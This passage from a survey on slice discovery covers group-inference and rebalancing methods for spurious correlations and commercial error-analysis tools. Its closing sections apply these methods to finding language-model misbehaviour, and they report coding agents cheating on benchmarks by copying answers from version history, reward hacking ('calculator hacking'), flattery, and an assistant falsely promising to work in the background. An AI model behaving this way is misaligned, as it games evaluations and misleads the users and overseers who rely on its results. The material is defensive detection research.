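*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced JTT, which uses a model's training errors instead of clustering. JTT trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times. The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the easy cue, such as the background, and fails where that cue is misleading.

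On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it, or 49 of about 257 images. Including each error 20 times raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training data to about 10%. JTT worked best when the first stage made 40 to 60 passes through the data. With more training, a network eventually memorises the rare images too and stops misclassifying them, so they no longer appear in the error set.

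Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had earlier trained two networks side by side. The first uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, so the network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

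where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss and $\ell_D$ its own. If the two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, the weight is 0.13. If they give 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.72.

This works only if the spurious cue is easier to learn than the intended one. Using a set of coloured digits, Nam and colleagues found that correlating colour with digit cut a network's accuracy at recognising digits from 96% to 50%. The same correlation had almost no effect on a network trained to recognise colours.

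*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which splits the data into two "environments" in which a reference classifier behaves as differently as possible. It measures how the loss in each environment would change if the classifier's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, more confidence would reduce its loss on waterbirds on water, while less confidence would reduce it on waterbirds on land. These effects partly cancel when the images are mixed, so EIIL puts the two kinds of image in different environments. Group DRO on the resulting environments reached 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% with the true groups.

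The newest of the four, XRM, comes from Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, so that every image is new to one of them. If that network confidently predicts the wrong class, XRM is likely to change the image's training label to match. With $n$ classes and a predicted probability of $p$, the chance of a change is

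$$\Big(p-\frac1n\Big)\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

For two classes, this is 0.8 at $p=0.9$ and zero at $p=0.5$. The changed labels make both networks rely more on the easy cue. Images that either network misclassifies at the end of training form one environment, and the rest form the other. Combining each environment with each class label gives the groups for group DRO.

### Tuning without group labels

JTT, Learning from Failure and EIIL don't need group labels for training, but someone has to choose their settings. In the main published results, researchers chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Here is worst-group accuracy with and without that help:

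| Method | Year | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 2020 | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 53.0% |
| George | 2020 | – | 76.2% | – | 53.7% |
| EIIL | 2020 | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 2021 | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| XRM and group DRO | 2023 | – | 88.1% | – | 89.1% |
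| Group DRO, true training groups | 2019 | 91.4% | – | 88.9% | – |

The results come from several teams, and most appear together in Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, so small differences mean little. Standard training's better CelebA score without group labels also comes from a different set of runs. The large drops are harder to dismiss. On CelebA, none of the three methods that had relied on validation labels beat standard training when those labels were unavailable. Liu and colleagues found an even larger drop, from 81.1% to 40.6%, when they tuned JTT for average accuracy.

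This is a serious objection to calling these methods group discovery. To label the validation set, a person must already know which groups matter.

Liu and colleagues accept that their method needs these labels but show that it needs few of them. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. This helps a developer who can't afford to label the training data, but only if they already know what the groups are.

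XRM needs no group labels to choose its settings, because it picks the ones that lead to the most changed labels. It averaged 80.4% across Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, almost the same as group DRO with human labels for both training and validation. But researchers developed XRM on benchmarks where they knew the easy cue was the wrong one.

### Data balancing and last-layer retraining

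Some of the apparent benefit of inferring groups may come from rebalancing the classes. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave several methods the same thorough tuning, with group labels in the validation set:

| Method | Training group labels? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
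| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest size | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

JTT did no better here than standard training. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each class matched or beat JTT without inferring any groups. Class balancing probably helps because the failing groups belong to rare classes. Only 15% of the CelebA training faces are blond, so balancing the classes gives more weight to blond faces, including those of blond men.

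Cutting every group to the size of the smallest did as well as group DRO, even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Group DRO did clearly better on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, scoring 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method. Without group labels in the validation set, every method's average over four datasets fell by at least 10 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

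Another rival method leaves most of the original network unchanged. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final layer. The method therefore retrains only that layer, on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

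Retraining only the last layer is quick and takes little compute, but it again requires someone to know the groups. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if a developer has a small set with group labels, it may be better to use it for retraining the last layer than for tuning a group inference method. Retraining may not fully remove the shortcut, though. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that it can improve performance on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

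Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, adapted both JTT and last-layer retraining to networks that learn by filling in missing table entries. On bank and census records, last-layer retraining on balanced data did better than JTT.

### When the easy cue is not the only problem

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut, but real data may have several, and removing one can make a model rely more on another. If a hospital balances its X-rays so that drains no longer predict collapsed lungs, the classifier may rely instead on a hospital tag that still predicts them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using images of cars in which both the background and a second object were correlated with the type of car. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance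 on the other. Worst-group accuracy won't reveal this if the groups are defined by only one of the cues.

A method may also train a model to ignore a cue the developer wanted it to use. Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of a coloured-digit task whose combined training data were statistically identical. In one, the digit's shape remained a reliable guide to the label at test time, and accuracy rose from 37% with standard training to 71% with XRM and group DRO. In the other, colour remained reliable, and accuracy fell from 85% to 57%. No algorithm could identify from the training data alone which cue would remain reliable, so the developer has to know this already or have data from another setting.

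Creager and colleagues found the same weakness in EIIL. When digit shape predicted the training labels better than colour did, standard training learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed.

### Predicted attributes in medical images

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, a method for medical images that lack recorded groups. CAPRA predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from each image, and uses a small set of images with recorded attributes to correct the predicted probabilities. It then gives the most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that are associated with large differences in error. On retinal photographs, it predicted image quality most reliably but gave age the most weight, because age was more closely tied to the classifier's failures.

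Li and colleagues added CAPRA to five training methods on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With JTT, for example, it rose from 60.3% to 73.2% on the retinal photographs and from 27.6% to 41.0% on skin lesions. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. They suggest that last-layer retraining had already captured most of the relevant group structure.

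Better groups may not account for all of these gains, because CAPRA also turns its predicted attributes into tokens that a classifier can use as extra input. On skin lesions, it raised the balanced accuracy of group DRO from 33.8% to 72.9%, which suggests that the original model did badly on most of the task, not just on a few hidden groups. CAPRA needs a list of attributes in advance, so it could not discover the chest-drain problem unless someone had already put drains on the list.

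### Whether better recovery makes a better model

CelebA provides the strongest evidence that cleaner groups make the trained model more robust. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered BiT features instead of the classifier's activations, their method, George, isolated blond men far more cleanly, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true group labels.

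On skin les images, George identified benign lesions photographed without a coloured patch with precision and recall above 97% once its smaller clusters were combined. However, retraining on the clusters did not improve the AUC for this group, and neither did retraining with the true labels (0.922 for standard training, 0.912 for George and 0.923 for true labels). The remaining errors probably reflect how hard these lesions are to classify, which reweighting the groups can't fix.

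JTT's error set shows that a purer group can even be worse for training. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, slightly more than half of the images in the Waterbirds error set were of waterbirds on water, a group on which standard training was already 96.3% accurate. When Liu and colleagues removed these images, which would count as contamination in slice discovery, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suggest that the images help because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

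They also replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The proportions of the groups seem to matter much more than which individual errors a method finds. Precision-at-10 is therefore a poor guide for choosing a method to retrain with, because it doesn't measure the proportions in the rest of the group.

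## Slice discovery in industrial tools

Commercial tools for finding a model's failures mostly use simpler techniques than research methods do. In many, an engineer defines groups of examples and the software only measures the model's performance on each one. Others look for groups automatically, usually by fitting a decision tree to recorded attributes or by clustering embeddings.

### Groups that engineers define

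TensorFlow Model Analysis is an open-source library that evaluates a model on labelled data, which it divides up as the user specifies. In an example from TensorFlow's setup guide, a user who names the column "country" gets separate results for every country. Naming both "country" and "city" gives results for every combination of the two, which may take a lot of computation, according to TensorFlow. Unlike Slice Finder, the library doesn't search for the worst combination, so a failure stays hidden in the average unless someone names the relevant column.

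Engineers can also write a slicing function, a short program that picks out a group that isn't labeled in the data. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu et al., 2019) gives the example of a developer whose self-driving car misses cyclists at night. One function uses pixel brightness to decide whether a photograph was taken at night, and another calls an existing bicycle detector.

These programs depend only on the input, unlike Domino's slicing functions. The night function therefore selects night photographs whether or not the model classified them correctly, which avoids the mistake about zebras with people. It also works on new, unlabeled photographs.

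Slicing functions make mistakes, for example when a tunnel looks like night. Chen and colleagues designed a network that tolerates such mistakes and uses the functions to improve training. The network first turns each input into a shared embedding. For each slice $i$, one component learns from the slicing function to produce a score $q_i$ for whether the input belongs to the slice. A second learns a specialised representation $r_i$, which gives a prediction with score $p_i$. There is also a "base slice" that contains all the data. The network then gives each representation the weight

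$$a_i=\frac{e^{q_i+|p_i|}}{\sum_j e^{q_j+|p_j|}}$$

and makes its final prediction from the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i r_i$. A slice's representation counts for more when the input probably belongs to the slice and the slice's own prediction is confident.

Suppose the only slice is "night", and a photograph has $q=2$ and $|p|=1.5$ for that slice, and $q=3$ and $|p|=0.2$ for the base slice. The totals are 3.5 and 3.2, so the night representation gets 57% of the weight. If a daytime photograph has $q=-3$ for the night slice and the other values are the same, the night representation gets about 1%. The finished network doesn't need the slicing functions, so these functions can use slow detectors or private data that won't be available in the product.

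Chen and colleagues tested the network on artificial data in which a straight line separated over 95% of the examples by class, and two small slices broke the pattern. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Shared network with a separate output for each slice | 96.7 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
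| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |

The mixture of experts did better overall and on one slice, but it copies the whole network, which becomes impractical with hundreds of slices. On real data, slice-based learning raised F1 by up to 19.0 points on individual slices and up to 4.6 overall.

Apple used this technique in Overton, a system for building and monitoring language products such as question answering. Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019) report in *Overton* that production applications commonly have hundreds of important subsets. A subset with only 0.1% of the queries can matter a great deal if it corresponds to an advertised feature. Engineers tag the examples in a slice, such as "nutrition-related queries", and Overton reports the model's accuracy on them. The engineers then correct or add labels in that slice. They identify the slices by studying the product's logs and using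 other tools, since Overton doesn't find slices itself.

There is good evidence that Apple used Overton. Overton had been in production for over a year when Ré and colleagues described it, and applications built on it had answered billions of queries. One system's F1 score rose by over 50 points on a slice of rare, highly ambiguous queries, with the same training data. Four products made between 40% and 82% fewer errors than the systems they replaced. But Overton also changed how teams trained models and labelled data for these products, so the four comparisons don't show how much the slices contributed. The 50-point gain is a single case, which Ré and colleagues probably chose because it was large.

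Snorkel AI's *Using data slices* describes a version of the company's commercial platform in which users create a slice by saving a filter or adding examples by hand, then track a language model's performance on it. They cannot use the slice directly for training, which was the main purpose of slice-based learning. Snorkel's separate open-source library does include a classifier that trains on slices.

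### Microsoft's error tree

Microsoft's Error Analysis, part of its Responsible AI dashboard, searches for groups automatically. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, it fits a decision tree that uses the data's recorded features to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. For each branch, it shows the number of examples, the error rate, and the branch's share of all errors. Barlow ranks its groups by multiplying the same last two measures. Error Analysis also lets the user choose one or two features and see the error rate for each combination of their values on a heat map.

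In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021), the Microsoft researcher Besmira Nushi demonstrated the tool on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model misclassified 23.65% of people overall, but the tree showed that it misclassified 96.77% of married people with capital gains above $4,401 and more than 12 years of education.

The tree may have found a group of high earners rather than an unusual weakness in the model. The model was very simple, with only three trees of its own. About 24% of the people in this census dataset earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted the lower income for everyone would have almost the same overall error rate. That model's errors would be concentrated where high earners are common, as they are among married graduates with large capital gains. The discovered groups of chest X-rays raised a similar doubt.

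Nushi shows how a user could discover this. The dashboard can plot the data in a group, and one plot shows that most people with more than 12 years of education earn over $50,000, while most people in the full dataset do not. Users can also see which features affect the model's predictions for a group, or change one person's details and run the model again. Changing one misclassified person's age from 32 to 42 corrected the prediction.

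None of these steps checks the group on new data. The tree searches many possible splits, so some of its groups may have high error rates only by chance, especially very small ones like those in Chung and colleagues' tree. A short list of conditions defines each group, so the user could easily check it by applying those conditions to held-out data.

The error tree also needs tabular features. Microsoft's *Use the responsible AI text dashboard (preview)* explains that, for text, the tool first extracts these features from each document, so the tree can only find failures that they reflect.

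Nushi and two of her colleagues also helped develop Barlow, but the error tree is simpler to use because its features already have names. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, Nushi says some research ideas are "so fancy that they cannot be used in the real world".

### Clustering in commercial tools

Scale AI's Nucleus, a tool for managing image datasets, comes closer to the research methods. According to Scale AI's *Underperforming Slices*, the user selects a dataset and a model, and Nucleus clusters the images by their embeddings. The user can choose the number of clusters. Nucleus then compares the model's mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, on each cluster with its score on the whole dataset. The user looks for what the images in a cluster have in common and can save the cluster as a slice.

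Scale AI claims that the clusters are visually and semantically coherent but gives no test results. If Nucleus forms the clusters before using the errors, it can miss failing groups for the same reason plain k-means does. The workflow also doesn't include a test on new images.

FiftyOne, an open-source image viewer from the company Voxel51, requires more input from the user. Its scenario analysis measures a model's performance on subsets that the user specifies, for example by weather or object size. A plugin adds clustering, but Voxel51's *Automated Clustering* describes this as an external project that is not part of the core software.

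Even measuring a subset can go wrong. In an example in Voxel51's *Evaluating Models*, a program labels images "sunny", "cloudy" or "rainy" at random, so the sunny images should be about as hard as the others. The detector's recall is similar, at 0.88 on the sunny images and 0.90 overall, but its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 1.00 on the sunny images and 0.42 overall. Precision is also exactly 1.00 in the other three subsets, including a random sample of 100 images, so the calculation probably leaves out false positives when it selects a subset. A user who trusted these figures would conclude that the detector never makes a false detection in sunny weather.

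Another example from Voxel51 shows how looking at the images can reveal that an apparent detector failure is a labeling error. The image with the most false positives showed a plate of carrots. The detector had marked individual carrots, but the annotation treated the whole plate as one object without marking it as a group.

Sliceguard, an open-source library, clusters embeddings and then looks for simple rules that describe the clusters. In *Finding data slices in unstructured data*, Suwelack demonstrates it on the CIFAR-100 photographs alongside a version of SliceLine. He first computed attributes such as darkness and blur for SliceLine to search. SliceLine reported that the classifier had trouble with maple, oak and willow trees that had a high "dark score". When Suwelack looked at these photographs, he found trees against bright backgrounds, though the score might lead a user to expect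 dark photographs.

Suwelack, whose company built Sliceguard, warns that a person must check the results because some will be spurious. He also says automatic search works best when the data have many recorded attributes.

Some tools make it easier to reuse a group after finding it. Giskard's *Create data slices* describes software that automatically writes slicing functions for groups on which a model does badly. Users can apply these functions to new data, including data from a deployed product, to check whether the failure persists.

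Aquarium's *Analyzing Model Inferences* describes a different use, in which a team saves a set of images and requires each new model to reach a certain score on them before deployment. This test can mislead if the team builds the set from the old model's errors. Suppose the old model was 90% accurate and the set contains 20 images it got wrong. A new model that is also 90% accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would get about 18 of them right and look much better than the old one. Real models tend to share some mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

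### Availability and maintenance in 2026

Microsoft made the Responsible AI dashboard generally available in its Azure cloud service in November 2022. The open-source version, Responsible AI Toolbox (formerly Responsible AI Widgets), seems to have had little recent development. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, a project listing from December 2025, dates the last code change to 7 February 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Error analysis* explains how to run the toolbox on Alibaba's platform.

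DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, counted about 4,600 weekly downloads of the toolbox's main package in May 2026. This is weak evidence of how many people use the error tree, because automated systems also download packages and the toolbox has many other features.

TensorFlow Model Analysis is more active. Its latest release, version 0.48.0, came out in June 2025, according to piwheels' *tensorflow-model-analysis*, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change in June 2026. Scale AI's *Getting Started* still listed Nucleus that month, although the guide to underperforming slices is several years old.

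A documented feature may not work. In *snorkelai.sdk.develop.ErrorAnalysis*, Snorkel AI described a tool for clustering a language model's failures but noted that it was "not operative" in version 25.8 of the platform. Snorkel AI's later documentation has no such warning. The tool groups similar errors from an evaluation, so its clusters don't show how often the model succeeds on similar inputs.

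### How teams find failures

Much of the evidence about practice comes from people who build or sell tools, and it suggests that engineers often notice a problem before they use software to investigate it. Chen and colleagues write that an engineer's idea of a slice typically comes from an earlier error analysis. Scale AI reports that data problems too often appear only after deployment. One customer found that its vehicle detector did badly in certain environments. Vehicles were mostly near the bottom of the training images, and the model had learned to associate that position with cars.

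*Preventing Your Vision AI Models From Failing in the Real World*, by Voxel51 executives Moore and Tran, describes a similar case at SafelyYou, a company that detects falls in care homes. Its system repeatedly mistook a statue of a dog for a fallen person. Staff used FiftyOne to examine the model's outputs, then retrained it and revised its categories. The false alarms had already exposed the problem, so the software helped diagnose the error rather than discover it.

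Another of their examples is closer to slice discovery. An agricultural company used embeddings of small image regions to find that its model was missing sprouting grain. But "sprouting" was already one of the company's three categories, so measuring accuracy by category should also have revealed the problem. Moore and Tran are promoting their product, and they don't report how many searches found nothing useful.

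*Zeno* (2023) studied how practitioners in several domains evaluate their models, and used the results to design a tool for examining a model's behaviour on chosen subsets. Its approach is closest to measuring performance on defined groups. Neither the tool's design nor the vendors' examples show how many teams regularly use automatic discovery.

Recent advice for people building products on language models also starts with human reading. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) recommends that a person read and annotate records of what the product did, while software updates the list of error categories and suggests which record to read next. It advises against asking a language model to invent the categories. hamel.dev's *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* suggests a pool of about 100 varied records and mentions clustering as one way to choose them. Used this way, clustering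 affects only which records a person reads, and the person decides what counts as a failure.

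## What the record predicts for finding behaviours of language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. A model may flatter its users or cheat on coding tasks in ways that nobody thought to test for. Behaviour discovery is the automated search of a language model's outputs for kinds of behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Many of its methods have the same parts as a slice discovery method:

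| Slice discovery | Behaviour discovery |
|---|---|
| Images or other inputs | Transcripts of conversations, or single steps of an agent's work |
| Embedding of each image | Embedding of the text, or of a summary written by a language model |
| Slice | Cluster of transcripts or steps |
| List of phrases to choose from | Language model that reads examples and writes a description |
| Correct labels | Often none, or a substitute such as the user's mood |

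An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts agents' steps in this way. The simplest version clusters the embeddings with k-means, then has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. Dar warns that long text is hard to cluster, partly because a step may contain blocks of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

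Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, extended Domino's approach to agents. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a language model summarise each action in two lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out file names and other details of the task. It embeds the summaries, maps them in two dimensions with t-SNE, and compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark. At each point $p$ on the map, it calculates

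$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the density of group $g$'s actions and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value marks something that one group does much more often than the others. A person then reads a few actions from that area and decides whether they are a problem.

### Where the two problems differ

Domino only works if we know which predictions are wrong, but a conversation about a break-up has no correct answer to compare with the model's reply. Hodoscope instead uses differences between groups as its signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used changes in the user's mood. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. This signal would probably miss behaviour that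 users enjoy, such as flattery. A person can also supply the missing judgements, as in the active slice discovery that Zhang and colleagues tested, but only once someone has noticed the behaviour.

A language model's output is also open-ended. Domino can start its clusters from a classifier's confusion matrix, but no such table covers everything a language model might do.

Other differences make the task easier. Domino can only choose a phrase from a list, whereas a language model can read an entire transcript and explain what went wrong. In one of Sheahan's examples, an assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and later admitted that it couldn't. A reader can see the problem only by comparing the messages. Investigators can also write new prompts and see how the model responds, so they aren't limited to the conversations they already have.

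If slice discovery is still a good guide despite these differences, its record suggests four predictions:

- Methods will miss rare and narrow behaviours first, since rare slices were the hardest for Domino and most methods on SpotCheck covered fewer of the narrower ones.
- When a model has several unwanted behaviours, methods will merge some of them.
- A fluent description will be weak evidence that the model behaves as described.
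- No method will find a behaviour that never occurs in the outputs it examines.

### How many transcripts a search needs

The last prediction is true by definition, but its practical importance depends on the size of the sample. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of transcripts, the chance that $n$ random transcripts contain no instance is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no instance of it, and a sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance. But a single instance can't form a cluster. Getting at least ten instances with 95% probability takes about 157,000 transcripts.

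Finding a behaviour also depends on recognising it in a transcript. If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 transcripts on average, and a judge (a language model that assesses transcripts) notices only half of the instances, the chance of finding none in 10,000 transcripts rises from 37% to 61%. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it will produce about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.5 correct detections.

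A company with many users can collect samples this large. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut off earlier conversations after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They argue that this makes coverage largely a "sample-size problem", though the audit must also be sensitive enough.

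In a retrospective test, the audit would have found a behaviour called calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues expected to detect new behaviours only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.

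However, a behaviour may be much rarer in the simulation than in real use. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A sample of 10,000 replies would have a 97% chance of containing at least one case at the real rate, but only a 16% chance at the simulated rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, so collecting more conversations would not have fixed them.

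### Finding cheating by coding agents

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three coding benchmarks where agents had cheated. In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's creators removed, but the original code was still in the project's version history. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In the SWE-bench test, which involved fixing bugs in real software, the history contained future fixes. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case of cheating in the list of actions to review:

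| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Clustering with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

HDBSCAN is an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves out the rest as noise. Zhong and colleagues used it to rank actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters formed by the other groups. They chose its settings using the correct answers, but the ranking still did worse than random order on SWE-bench. They explain that it can't separate one-off oddities from behaviour that a model repeats. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because without them the embeddings reflected the project more than what the agent was trying to do.

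These positions assume that the reviewer knows which group to examine. Someone who didn't know which of five models was cheating might have to read the start of five lists. The cheating was also fairly common, at 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench and about 2% on SWE-bench, more than a hundred times the rate in the example above. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that the signal weakens if every group behaves the same way.

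The Commit0 discovery was new, and the benchmark's maintainers tested it by removing the version history. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks, in which case MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others two each. A loss of two could be partly chance. The case against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong because its transcripts also show it copying the original code.

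A language model could easily have missed this kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from SWE-bench in which an agent retrieved the answer from the version history. Claude called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Even accurate examples of a discovered behaviour can make a judge worse at detecting it. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the judges' instructions, GPT-4o-mini's AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.967 to 0.926. They suggest the examples may have led the stronger judge to focus too narrowly on those kinds of cheating.

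### Checking apparent patterns in benchmark errors

Ordinary slice discovery applies directly to language models when their answers can be marked right or wrong. Repantis and colleagues tested how reliable its findings are, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a procedure called Janus. Janus takes a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates on questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no values among the questions to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance.

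Janus looks for the lowest threshold $\tau$ at which

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}\le 0.10 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of real properties, $K$ the number of decoys, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of each with a difference of at least $\tau$. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, suppose five properties and two decoys pass a threshold of 30 points. The left side is 0.41 × 2 / 5 = 0.16, so the threshold is too low. If only one decoy passes, it is 0.08, and all five properties go on to a second test. On held-out questions, the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

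Repantis and colleagues first tried Janus on 160 questions about linked tables, some of which they had made harder by requiring more lookups. The model got 65.0% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. Janus confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved the extra lookups and so reflected the same weakness.

They then sampled 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2, two public benchmarks. SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85–93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. Janus tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none passed the first stage. A standard correction for multiple testing gave the same result.

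SliceLine's groups may still be real. They combined two or three properties, while Janus tested properties one at a time. The samples were also too small to detect most real differences. In simulations, the true gap had to be about 36 or 37 points for Janus to have an 80% chance of confirming a pattern with a sample like MuSiQue's, and 46 or 47 points with one like LongBench v2's. Janus confirmed gaps of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, so it would probably miss a gap as small as the hip-fracture detector's eight points.

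In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but the gap was only 5 points on held-out questions, which shows how unreliable such small samples are. Repantis and colleagues also note that Janus "cannot recover a failure mode that was not proposed".

### Generating the inputs

Active search is a way round small samples. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start with benchmark questions and have a language model write new ones, using web search and Python to check the answers. ProbeLLM alternates between "macro" search, which tries new topics, and "micro" search, which varies a question to see whether the failure recurs. To decide which earlier question $v$ to build on, it uses the score

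$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}} ,$$

where $N(v)$ is the number of new questions already based on $v$, $E(v)$ is how many of them the model got wrong, $u$ is the question's parent in the search tree, and $\beta$ controls how much the search favours less explored questions.

Suppose $N(u)=100$, and one question has led to six failures in ten attempts while another has led to one failure in two attempts. With $\beta=1$, the questions score 1.28 and 2.02, so ProbeLLM picks the second. With $\beta=0.1$, they score 0.67 and 0.65, so it picks the first.

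ProbeLLM then clusters the failures with HDBSCAN. Huang and colleagues add a description of the error to each question before embedding it, so that the questions aren't grouped merely by topic. A language model describes each cluster after reading typical failures, failures at the cluster's edge, and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers should help to prevent the mistake about zebras with people, because they show where the failure stops.

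Llama 3.1 8B got 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38–67% of those from an earlier method, AutoDetect. For four models, the failures ProbeLLM found formed between 10 and 19 clusters, while failures on existing benchmarks formed between two and six. This suggests that ProbeLLM wasn't just asking many versions of the same hard question. The total number of clustered failures was broadly similar, so the extra clusters weren't just the result of having more errors.

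More clusters need not mean more distinct weaknesses, though, because macro search is designed to change the topic. Huang and colleagues had no list of planted failures with which to check what ProbeLLM missed. HDBSCAN also left 32% to 51% of the failures unclustered, and therefore without a description. ProbeLLM requires questions with checkable answers, so it can't be used to find behaviours such as flattery.

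In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied active search to text-to-image models. They combined 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, generated 25 images for each combination they tried, and had another model check the images. If fewer than 80% passed, they recorded the combination as an error slice and skipped every longer combination that included it. This search resembles Slice Finder's and assumes that adding an attribute never makes an image easier to generate. They acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which is less ambiguous than "a strawberry".

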